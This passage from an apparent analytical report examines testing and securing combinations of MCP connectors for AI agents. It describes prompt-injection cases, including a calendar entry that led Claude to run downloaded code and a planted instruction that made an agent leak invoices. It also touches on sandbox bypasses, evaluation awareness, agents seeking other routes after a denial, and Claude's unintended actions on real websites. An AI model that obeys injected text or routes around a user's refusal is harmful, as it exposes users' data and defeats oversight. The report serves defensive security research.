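But 5.2 million runs is a minimum. Installing two connectors together tests little unless the model uses both, and if every pair needs its own task, the tester again needs 234 million tasks. Someone also has to open accounts with thousands of services and decide which results count as harm. Testing every triple is impractical even if one session can test all the triples it contains. A session of ten connectors contains 120 triples, so covering every possible triple takes at least 14 billion runs, which would take the same thousand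 computers more than 260 years.

The registry is growing too. At the rate Afsar measured, about 195 connectors a day, each day adds some 4.2 million new pairs.

### How many connectors a failure needs

Testers of ordinary software have the same problem and a partial answer to it. Between 1999 and 2004, researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, studied how many factors, such as settings or input values, had to coincide before a program failed. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most failures. In a web server described by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), roughly 40% of failures required only one factor, another 30% required two, and almost 90% required three or fewer. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) cites similar figures from several projects, where tests of all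 pairs could detect over 70% of faults and tests of all triples about 90%. NIST has never seen a failure that required more than six factors.

If connectors behaved the same way, testing pairs and triples would reveal most problems, and nobody would have to test sets of ten. Willison's test for data theft fits this pattern, since it looks for three abilities, and supplying them takes at most three connectors. But nobody has measured whether connectors in general follow the pattern. NIST's figures come from accidental failures, whereas an attacker looks for the rare combination that works.

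A model can also cause harm in one run and not in the next. In the attacks by Zhao and colleagues, most of the tool chains that leaked data did so in only some of ten attempts. If a pair of connectors causes harm in one run in ten, a tester needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

A second NIST result implies that a few tests could cover every pair of settings for the whole registry, but each test would install more connectors than any model could sensibly use. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, and NIST researchers have built test sets for more than 2,000 factors. If each connector is a factor with two settings, installed or not, 18 tests are enough for the registry. However, each test sets all the factors at once, so every run would install about half the registry, or more than 10,000 connectors.

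### Grouping connectors, or testing only popular ones

Testers could instead group connectors by the access they give and test one from each group. PolicyLayer's *The State of MCP Security* (2026) sorts 517,973 tools into six categories: read, write, execute, destructive, financial and other. A connector can offer any mixture of these, so there are at most 64 types of connector and 2,080 pairs of types, including pairs of the same type. With ten connectors per session, 72 runs would be enough to cover every pair.

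The best evidence for grouping comes from Li and colleagues, who found that whether a model copied planted passwords depended more on the route the data took than on the model. By a rough statistical measure, the route was about twice as informative as the model (62% against 32%). When saving browser content, all five models copied secrets in at least two thirds of runs, but they almost never copied a secret that was merely near the work. However, the experiment used the same eight connectors throughout, so it doesn't show that two different browser connectors would behave alike.

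Testing one connector from each group may miss dangerous combinations, because connectors in the same group can work very differently. Anthropic's Git connector helped run an attacker's commands because it could turn any folder into a repository. A tester who had chosen another version-control connector to represent the group might have found nothing. The groupings are also uncertain. PolicyLayer sorts tools mainly by the verbs in their names and marks only 0.3% of its labels as verified. A tool that fetches web pages would normally count as a reading tool, though an attacker may be able to send data out through it.

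Finer groups would catch more of these differences, but there would again be a large number of combinations to test. Tang and colleagues sorted public tools into 58,915 functions, which form 1.7 billion pairs, more than the registry's connectors form.

Testing only popular connectors looks easier. In Stein's data, 13 connectors accounted for 79.3% of connector downloads from NPM. They form 78 pairs, and a tester could try all 8,191 possible sets of them.

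The shortcut misses many sets because people mix popular connectors with obscure ones. If each connector a user installs has a 79.3% chance of being one of the 13, a set of five would come entirely from the tested group only 31% of the time. This estimate is crude because people don't choose at random and downloads are a poor record of who runs what. But it shows why connectors that make up a large share of downloads can cover a much smaller share of complete sets. The shortcut also leaves out the private connectors that companies build for themselves.

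### Two risk curves from security companies

Two companies have published figures for how quickly risk grows with the number of connectors. Both sell products that control or test agents' use of tools.

PolicyLayer found that 43.28% of 32,820 connectors had at least one tool that destroys data or runs commands. It then calculated the chance that a set of five includes such a connector:

1 − (1 − 0.4328)^5 = 94.1%

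For ten connectors the same formula gives 99.7%. It assumes that users choose each connector at random, independently of the others. PolicyLayer acknowledges that this is an approximation and says overlap between connectors makes the true figure "slightly lower".

The difference could be noticeable. For example, half of all users might be programmers, with a dangerous tool in 70% of the connectors they choose, compared with 17% for other users. The average would still be about 43%, but the chance that a set of five connectors includes at least one with a dangerous tool would drop to about 80%. PolicyLayer also counted every connector in its catalogue once, regardless of how many people use it.

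Even an accurate version of this curve would not measure the danger of combining tools. A set counts as dangerous as soon as one connector can delete something, which somebody would find by checking that connector alone. The curve therefore shows how quickly people collect powerful tools, which is useful to know, but not whether two harmless tools become dangerous together.

Pynt (2025) tried to measure the risk of combining connectors. It examined 281 connectors and found that 72% offered a sensitive action, such as writing files or running code, and 13% took in text from untrusted sources. It counted the 9% that did both as high-risk. According to Pynt's *State of MCP Security*, the risk rises to 36% with two connectors and 92% with ten.

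Independent choice doesn't produce these numbers. If each connector has a 9% chance of being high-risk, the chance for ten is 1 − 0.91^10 = 61%. That calculation is too strict, though, because one connector could supply the untrusted text and another the sensitive action. Allowing for this, the chance for N connectors is

1 − 0.87^N − 0.28^N + 0.24^N

Here 0.87 is the share of connectors that take in no untrusted text, 0.28 is the share without a sensitive action, and 0.24 is the share with neither. The results are still well below Pynt's:

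| Connectors | Pynt's figure | One connector must do both | Two connectors may share the roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% |

If 13% of connectors take in untrusted text and each connector appears equally often, at most 26% of pairs can include one of them, however people pair them. Pynt's figure of 36% for two connectors is therefore possible only if its pairs contain an unusually large share of such connectors, or if it defines risk differently.

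*MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Pynt's researcher, Golan Yosef, did not disclose the formula behind the published values. Pynt's summary refers readers to the full report for the method. For three or more connectors, the values match what would result if each connector independently had a 22% chance of being dangerous. The 22% may be the sum of Pynt's 13% and 9%, which would count the high-risk connectors twice. This is only a guess, and it predicts 39% for two connectors instead of the published 36%.

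The number has nevertheless spread. VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability* reported that ten connectors create "a 92% probability of exploitation", which would mean that attackers succeed against nearly everybody who installs ten. Pynt had instead counted configurations that could allow an attack. It also demonstrated a few real attacks, including an email that led an agent to run code, but these don't confirm the curve.

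Zhao and colleagues called the tools to see what each one did, so their counts give a more cautious estimate. Ten connectors drawn at random from their collection would together have all three abilities in Willison's test about 20% of the time. The true share is probably higher, since their counts are probably too low and people who want useful agents don't install connectors at random.

### Who runs connectors together now

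Academic benchmarks are the most systematic tests of several connectors at once, but most measure whether the model finishes its task. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks with 36 real connectors. Of these tasks, 98.6% need at least two connectors, and the average task needs 2.55. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark, completed 82.2% of the tasks.

The score depends only on whether the final answer contains the right facts, so a model that copies a password into a shared document and then answers correctly would still get full marks. The benchmark's 36 connectors form only 630 pairs, fewer than three in every million pairs in the registry. LiveMCPBench, which Bandi and colleagues list among earlier benchmarks, has 70 connectors and so 2,415 pairs.

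How researchers choose connectors also affects which combinations get tested. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) picked two to five connectors from the same category for each task in *MCPEvol-Bench*. This produces sensible tasks but leaves out combinations across categories, such as a research tool with a payment tool.

Fewer benchmarks test for harm. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tests attacks that come from the connector, the host application or the user, but leaves out those that aren't specific to MCP. Li and colleagues measured leaks that occur without an attacker, but their eight connectors make only 28 pairs. Zha and colleagues searched thousands of connectors for harmful tool chains, but only chains within a single connector.

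Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published directory rules require testing a connector alongside other people's connectors. Host applications are better placed to check combinations because they have the complete list of tools for each session. A host could at least compare that list with combinations that researchers have already found to be dangerous, though the protocol doesn't require this.

Employers can test combinations most easily. A company that allows 20 connectors has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, few enough to test them all. But Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, points out that companies normally review one supplier at a time, while an agent's risk depends on everything it can use. The team that approved the payroll connector in March may not review it again when somebody requests an email connector in June.

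Model developers run many safety tests with tools. Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.1 model for malicious coding and computer use, for running influence campaigns by itself, and for resistance to prompt injection. Its summary describes these tests by kind of misuse and does not list connectors that ran together. Such tests show more about how a model responds to a harmful request or a planted instruction than about whether a particular file connector and email connector are safe together.

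An attack's success can depend heavily on how it reaches the model. OpenAI publishes a system card describing the tests of each new model. Citing one of these cards, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed an injected instruction directly into the chat. Attacks succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach someone who uses connectors.

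The most useful tests would start with the sets that people run. Model developers and makers of host applications could count how often each set appears in the tool lists they receive, without reading anybody's messages. They could then test the thousand most common sets, which would protect more people than testing a thousand drawn at random from the registry.

### Tests with less access than users give

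Testers usually give a model less access than its users do. Bandi and colleagues ran their connectors in isolated containers, fixed each connector's version and allowed connections only to approved addresses. These limits let other researchers repeat the test and keep a model's mistakes from causing damage outside it.

Anthropic recently had to impose such limits on itself because tests with real access can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. It reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. The company then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

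A failure in a restricted test is still informative. If a model tries to send a tax return to a stranger through a fake email tool, it might well do the same with a real one. A pass is weaker evidence. The model may have avoided harm because it lacked a tool that users have, or because the imitation website contained none of the odd text found on real ones. Spera's proof also shows that a safe result for a small set doesn't guarantee the same result for a larger one.

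The model may also notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions this problem in a note added in September about its alignment tests, and warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This warning applies especially to open connectors, because each user can create a setting that the developer never tried.

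Testers can bring tests closer to real use with realistic copies of email systems, databases and websites that record what a model tries to do. Copying a few common services well is practical, but copying most remote connectors is much harder because only the operator has the code.

### How long a result lasts

A test covers connectors only as they were that day. They can later drift, meaning that what they offer or do changes after somebody has checked or installed them. Kraishan's census is the largest measurement of drift in the official registry, which by August 2026 held 72,606 version records going back to September 2025.

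Of the 21,643 connectors, 8,900 had more than one version. Kraishan compared each version's description, the packages it installs and its web address with those of the next version. At least one of these changed in 51.1% of the 8,900. Kraishan calls a change silent if the connector's identifiers stay the same while its description or destination changes, and found silent changes in 40.6%. The web addresses of 370 connectors (4.2%) moved to a different host while their names stayed the same.

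Many of these changes were probably harmless. Correcting a typo in a description counts as a silent change, and most connectors with silent changes had a new description. The percentages also leave out connectors with only one version. Across the whole registry, 21% had changed and 1.7% had moved to another host. Kraishan expects that most of the moves were routine, such as an author switching hosting companies. But the registry can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't alert people who already installed the connector.

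However, the census can't detect changes to tools, which matter most to a tester. None of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition, because the registry has no place for one. An author could add a tool for deleting files, or completely change what `send_email` does, and the registry wouldn't show it.

Liu and colleagues followed 515 connectors through 9,273 versions on NPM and found that the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. They also checked 1,869 remote connectors every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. About two in five of the public connectors in *Exposed by Design* disappeared within three days.

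Drift can make a model worse at using a set of connectors together. Liu and colleagues had a language model edit 123 connectors to imitate real updates, then tested 12 models on tasks that needed several of them. GPT-5.4 did 13.7% worse after the changes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4% worse. Adding and modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made little difference. These scores measure task completion, and nobody has yet measured how much drift affects safety.

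Among the connectors that changed in Kraishan's census, the median time from publication to the first change was zero days. The registry records when authors publish, not when people install, so this doesn't support Kraishan's inference that a user's check at installation typically describes a connector that has already changed the same day. Someone who installs a connector in its third month installs it after the early corrections. A tester might therefore avoid some wasted work by waiting a week or two after a connector first appears.

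#### Whether unstable connectors are also less secure

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 connectors for eight kinds of weakness. To find out how far to trust the scanner, Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand, along with 120 files in which it had found nothing. Only 56% of the findings were real. Two of the 120 files contained a problem that the scanner had missed. Its precision, meaning the share of its findings that were real, varied widely:

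| Weakness | Connectors flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a login | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Depends on packages without a fixed version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Fetches any web address it receives | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Runs commands hidden in its input | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Has broader access than it needs | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Stores passwords or keys carelessly | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
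| Passes the user's credentials to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Instructions hidden in tool descriptions | 0% | — | — |

After correction, roughly 7.6% of connectors had a serious weakness, down from 11.1%. One person made all the judgments, so the precision figures are uncertain. The zero in the last row conflicts with the 5.5% Hasan and colleagues reported, but they examined different connectors with a different method, and Kraishan's scanner can't recognise disguised instructions.

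Connectors with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suspects that careless development leads to both the silent changes and the serious findings. Project size could also explain part of the link, because the scanner found more problems in larger projects and the comparison doesn't adjust for size. Silent changes are still an easy-to-check clue about which connectors to examine first. GitHub stars are less useful because they had almost no correlation with the number of findings, although the most popular tenth of connectors had the lowest rate of serious findings, at 7.5%.

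#### One line of code and a set of ten

VentureBeat reports that a single line of code, first added in version 1.0.16, made the malicious email package `postmark-mcp` copy emails to a hidden recipient. Somebody who had tested the previous version could have been right to approve it. The package kept its name, and sending a hidden copy doesn't require a new tool or a different description. No earlier test of the package, alone or with other connectors, would have covered the new version.

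Users who had locked their installation to an earlier version would have avoided the hidden copies. But locking the version also blocks later repairs, such as the ones Anthropic made to its Git connector. Users of remote connectors can't lock the version.

The more connectors a set contains, the sooner a test of it goes out of date. If each connector has a 5% chance of changing in any month, independently of the others, one connector has an 86% chance of staying unchanged for three months, while a set of ten has a 21% chance (0.95^30). With a monthly chance of 2%, the figure for ten would be 55%, and with 10% it would be 4%. The 5% is an assumption, because the census covers connectors of very different ages and doesn't give a monthly rate. An update to a shared library could also change several connectors at once. The model and the host application change too, which can make a result outdated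 even if no connector does.

However, when one connector changes, a tester has to repeat only the pairs that include it, which is 9 of the 45 pairs in a set of ten. If 5% of connectors change each month, the company with 20 approved connectors would have on average one change and 19 pairs to retest, which an automated test could do overnight. At the same rate, somebody testing the whole official registry would have to repeat almost 23 million pairs every month.

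## User permission and the duties of developers

A company can retest its approved connectors, but someone who installs connectors at home usually has no test results, only a permission dialog. If the user's consent could replace testing, it would matter much less that nobody has tested their particular combination of connectors.

The Model Context Protocol specification relies heavily on user consent. Under its principles, users must "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", and hosts must get the user's consent before running any tool. But the maintainers wrote "must" in lower case, which isn't binding, and they acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. Formally, they only recommend that developers build good consent screens into their applications.

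### What informed consent would require

People learn what a connector does by testing it. A user's consent only determines who accepts the risk. Patients can give informed consent to an operation because someone else has already studied its dangers, but a user who consents to an untested set of connectors has to work out the dangers herself.

To give informed permission, a user would need to know what each tool does and what the whole set allows. Usually she has only the tool author's description, which hosts are supposed to treat as untrusted unless they trust the connector it came from. If she approves an email connector in May and a file connector in June, she approves each one separately, without being told that together they allow a tax return on her computer to be emailed out. Someone would also have to ask her again whenever the set changed or one of its tools started behaving differently.

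Host applications could provide some of this. A host could warn her that the new connector will let the model read private files and send email in the same session. It could also store the tool descriptions she approved and ask again when one changes. But it would miss changes to a remote connector's code, and it can't show her test results for a pair that nobody has tested.

Her consent also covers only her. Her inbox holds letters from the clinic and messages from friends, who never agreed to let a model handle them.

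### A calendar entry that ran code

In February 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, reported that a single calendar entry could be used to take over a computer running Claude's desktop extensions. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which a user asked Claude to check the latest events in Google Calendar and "take care of it". A human assistant would probably have looked for scheduling conflicts. But one entry contained plainly worded instructions to download some code and run it. Claude read the entry through the calendar connector and followed the instructions through a connector that can run programs. LayerX named Desktop Commander as an example.

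Both connectors worked as intended. The calendar connector returned an entry, and the other ran a command. This case shows the composition problem more clearly than Anthropic's Git and Filesystem connectors do, because the Git connector itself had bugs.

LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and counted 50 affected extensions with more than 10,000 active users. It did not report how many of those users had both a calendar connector and one that runs programs, so the number exposed to this attack may be much smaller.

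Anthropic declined to fix the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes the company as saying that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks the product is designed to withstand. Anthropic described the desktop app's MCP support as a tool for local development, in which users choose the connectors and set their permissions. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has deliberately installed these tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic advises users to be as careful with connectors as with other third-party software.

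This is a reasonable position. Someone who installs a program for running commands has asked for a model that can run commands, and operating system makers don't usually consider it a flaw when a program does what its user installed it to do. A fixed ban on passing calendar text to such a tool would also block legitimate uses, such as a programmer who keeps a weekly maintenance job in her calendar and wants the model to carry it out.

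LayerX argued that calendar data should never reach a tool that runs code unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once. The user in the test had agreed to let Claude read the calendar and run commands, but not to let anyone who can get an entry into the calendar choose the commands, and neither installation includes a question about that. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal researcher, called for a "shared responsibility" model that defines who is responsible for each layer of an AI tool's security. In his view, people have to give these tools deep access to benefit from them, and the companies then don't consider themselves responsible if something goes wrong.

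LayerX wrote that the attack needed no confirmation prompt, while Anthropic said that the user must have switched the prompts off. Both can be true if the tester had earlier told the app to stop asking. In that case, Anthropic is right that the user's choice exposed her. But LayerX has the better argument about what the choice meant, because a person who clicks "always allow" for a harmless command has not considered a later command from a stranger.

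### How local connectors start

OX Security's dispute with Anthropic in April 2026 concerned an earlier step, in which a host application starts a local connector by running a command, usually one from a settings file. The official developer kits run whatever command the application gives them. That is fine when the user or a trusted developer wrote the command, but some products let outsiders supply or change it, for example through a web page. An outsider could then run programs on the product's computers.

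OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design flaw in MCP itself. The researchers ran commands on six live services and listed ten affected products, three of which had released fixes by then. Several AI code editors were also vulnerable, but Windsurf was the only one where the attack needed no action from the user.

OX wanted Anthropic to change the kits, because one change would protect every product built on them. OX's researchers had instead made more than 30 separate reports to individual projects. When so many teams make the same mistake with the same kits, the kits may make that mistake too easy.

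According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", described it as a secure default and said that each product's developer was responsible for checking the input. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position on the related question of malicious connectors, stating that a malicious local connector "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the channel between host and connector "is not a sandbox". Within its limits, the defence is strong, because starting a program means running a command, and a developer kit cannot determine whether that command came from the product's owner or an intruder.

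According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, the company proposed four changes:

- The kits would run only commands declared in advance in a manifest, a file that describes the connector.
- They would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before building a command from changeable parts.
- Marketplaces would require security manifests signed by verified developers.

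Blocking risky programs would give only limited protection. Upsonic, one of the ten products on OX's list, already restricted which commands could run, but the researchers got around this by using the options of a permitted program. Many connectors start through general package runners, so a useful list of permitted commands has to include them, even though they can download and run almost anything.

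The "dangerous mode" is the easiest change to defend. Careful developers would only have to add one line of code, and the others would be made to notice what they were doing. Even if the behaviour isn't a bug, as Anthropic says, leaving the default as it is could still be a mistake.

OX's headline figures, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations, are a better measure of how widely people use the kits than of how many systems an outsider could enter. A downloaded kit creates this risk only if the product built with it lets someone untrusted influence the command.

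User consent was mostly irrelevant in the web services on OX's list, because the people using them never saw a command. It matters more for one-click installation on a personal computer, where the Model Context Protocol security guidance requires the host to show the full command, identify it as potentially dangerous and let the user cancel. The guidance only recommends running the connector in a sandbox, which would protect even a user who didn't understand the command. The mandatory protection therefore depends on the user understanding a line of code.

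### How people use approval prompts

Many host applications never ask the user to approve a tool call. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined the code of 1,723 open-source applications that use connectors. Only 37.2% could stop a tool call until the user approved it, while 77.2% had a list or switch that controls which connectors or tools are active, and 90.8% kept logs. One application in five had neither an approval step nor such a list or switch, so a model could call any of its tools at any time.

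A language model did most of the sorting, and Majeed and colleagues found that it agreed with their labels more than 95% of the time. The 37.2% figure may still make ordinary chat apps look worse than they are, because nearly a third of the applications were developer tools or background infrastructure, where a prompt might make little sense. The study also leaves out closed products such as ChatGPT. It can show that an approval step exists in the code, but not whether people read the prompts.

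The largest measurement of how users respond to permission prompts comes from Claude Code and concerns commands on a programmer's computer rather than connectors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users catch dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

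The testers worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects, so people may be more careful in real life. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if the true catch rate were three times the reported 13.6%, most dangerous commands would still get through.

In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off. But when Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. People do seem to exercise judgment when they can understand what they're being asked to approve and aren't asked too often.

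Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a permission prompt should show. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but nothing in the request shows that the file contains what the user had said to leave out.

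The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests, half of them harmful. The second and third screens in the table each showed more than the one above. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, reorganized around a statement of the combined effect.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
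|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last drop, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance in a study of this size. People using the best screen still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and the statement made no difference when the harm depended on a connection across several steps. The better screens also took about twice as long to read, which matters to someone who gets a hundred prompts a day.

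The volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, even with the plainest screen. One likely reason is that half of the requests they reviewed were harmful, which keeps people alert. Harmful requests are rare in everyday use, so Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to how closely people read ordinary prompts. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is probably more useful for estimating how much a redesign could help.

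Other researchers have looked at why people stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of them the same cases, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine, but whoever approves it approves everything inside the script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line, which people without technical training usually can't judge.

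*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so these approvals should not all be read as trust. It also raises the problem that an agent denied permission may look for another way to do the same thing. This is helpful if the user objected only to that tool, but alarming if she objected to the action itself. Another way is more likely to exist when many connectors are installed.

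Anthropic has since moved away from prompts in its own products. In October 2026 it announced that an automated check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The change doesn't directly contradict its February statement about the calendar, because that statement relied on users' decisions to install tools and turn off prompts. But it is harder to hold users responsible for what they permit after measuring how little attention they give to granting permission.

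### What the EU Code asks of model developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is unusually specific about tools. Model developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it that summer, but Meta refused. The Act's duties also apply to companies that didn't sign, and the Commission could begin fining developers for breaches in August 2026.

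The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and was drafted on the assumption that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. An appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely. It lists skill at using tools as a capability, and access to tools separately as an affordance, along with the level of human oversight and the number of users.

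The chapter's glossary counts "versions with access to different tools" as versions of a model, which, read literally, would make each user's set of connectors a separate version. The Code does not require a test of every set, because its duties refer to "relevant" versions and "material" changes. It does require safety evaluations to match the expected conditions of use, including the tools a model will have, as far as the developer knows of them.

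Developers also have to update their safety report when they have good reason to think a change has seriously weakened their case that the risks are acceptable. One example of such a change is "access to additional tools". If a developer adds its own payment tool to a model and the tool weakens that case, the developer has to complete a new risk assessment before releasing the change. If 10,000 users install a stranger's payment connector, the developer has made no change, and must act only if it has reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold.

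The documentation duty is similarly limited, since developers have to describe how other software uses their model only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". A company can't reasonably be asked to document connectors it has never heard of, but the clause also gives it little reason to look for them. However, another part of the chapter requires developers to gather information about a model's affordances after release, and suggests watching software repositories and public forums. A developer whose own computers receive the tool lists could hardly claim to be unaware of the most common tools.

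The Code would not help the user whose tax return reached a stranger, because the systemic risks it names are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and the manipulation of whole populations. It also binds only developers of models, so companies that make only host applications and people who write connectors have no duties under this chapter.

### Official guidance and the unpaid author

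Other governments' guidance on agents is mostly voluntary and addressed to organisations. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, first published in January 2026, advises companies to limit the tools and data available to each agent they use and to require human approval at important points. In the United States, NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advised designers to limit what a misled model can do. The evidence on approval supports such limits more than it supports adding another consent screen.

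None of this binds a student who writes a Gmail connector and puts it on GitHub for free, and EU law mostly exempts her too. The AI Act requires suppliers of tools for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to agree in writing with the system's maker on what information they will provide, but this rule does not apply to tools under a free and open-source licence. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products first sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

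A developer who gives away a connector still has some duties. Stealing data through it is a crime whether or not she charges for it, and a directory that lists it can impose its own rules. If a company builds the connector into a product it sells, the new liability rules allow an injured customer to claim from the company. Liability is less clear when a host application only lets users add the connector themselves, because the company behind the application can argue that the user put the two together.

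A duty to test would probably lead many unpaid authors to stop publishing, and the rest still couldn't test every combination. The host application's maker, which was Anthropic in the calendar case, is better placed to test, partly because it designs the permission screen.

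## Whether limits on tools can replace tests of combinations

The maker of a host application can't test every set of connectors its users put together, but it can enforce rules that hold for any set. For example, after a model opens the user's tax folder, the host could block emails to anyone except the user for the rest of the session. The rule would also cover file connectors that nobody has written yet. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* argues for guarantees of this kind, even if they make agents less independent and less useful. Researchers have measured how many fewer tasks agents complete under some of these limits.

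### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The dentist's patient might allow her assistant to move calendar events but not delete them, and to email only the clinic. Progent, a system that checks every tool call against written rules like these, cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. The protection depends on the quality of the rules, which someone has to write for each kind of task.

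A sandbox enforces limits from outside the connector, so it works even if the connector's code is malicious. As long as the sandbox has no flaws, a program inside it can't open files or reach addresses outside it. Singh and Srinivasa ran a coding agent in a sandbox without network access and observed no harm from their attacks. However, the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one group and 12 of 24 in another. All the runs it didn't complete involved uploading something.

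They then let a program outside the sandbox deliver requests to one approved address. The uploads worked again, but so did an attack that added a secret to the upload, because the rule checked only where a request was going. A further check for lines copied from the secrets file let all the harmless tasks through, but two attacks got past it by sending a secret value without the rest of its line. These were small experiments with one model, but most useful agents have to send data somewhere, and each route they use needs a rule about what may be sent.

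### Labels and who vouches for them

A rule about private data or strangers' text works only if the host knows which tools handle them. MCP's labels show whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties ("open-world"). If a tool's author omits the labels, the defaults are open-world and potentially destructive.

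The connector's author writes the labels, so they guarantee nothing by themselves. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), hosts are not supposed to trust the labels unless they trust the connector. When the maintainers were designing the labels, Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use information it can't trust. One answer is for a directory or an employer to check the labels and vouch for them.

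Even accurate labels describe one tool at a time. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) adapted the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, into a fuller description that records each tool's inputs, its safeguards and whether it supplies or sends out data. The inventory helped them find faults such as a recipient field that accepts any address, but they needed records of actual calls to establish that data had passed from one tool into another.

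Publishers also use labels unevenly. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools from remote connectors in the official registry (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026). Of these tools, 74% had at least one label, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of all the tools and labelled every one. Without that publisher, the labelled share was 52.8%. In Afsar's random sample of local connectors, 72 had labels on every tool, 122 had no labels, and no connector had labels on only some of its tools.

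### Rules against certain mixtures

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three-part test into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. An email assistant could follow the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, working in a test mailbox, or sending only to trusted recipients. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting files.

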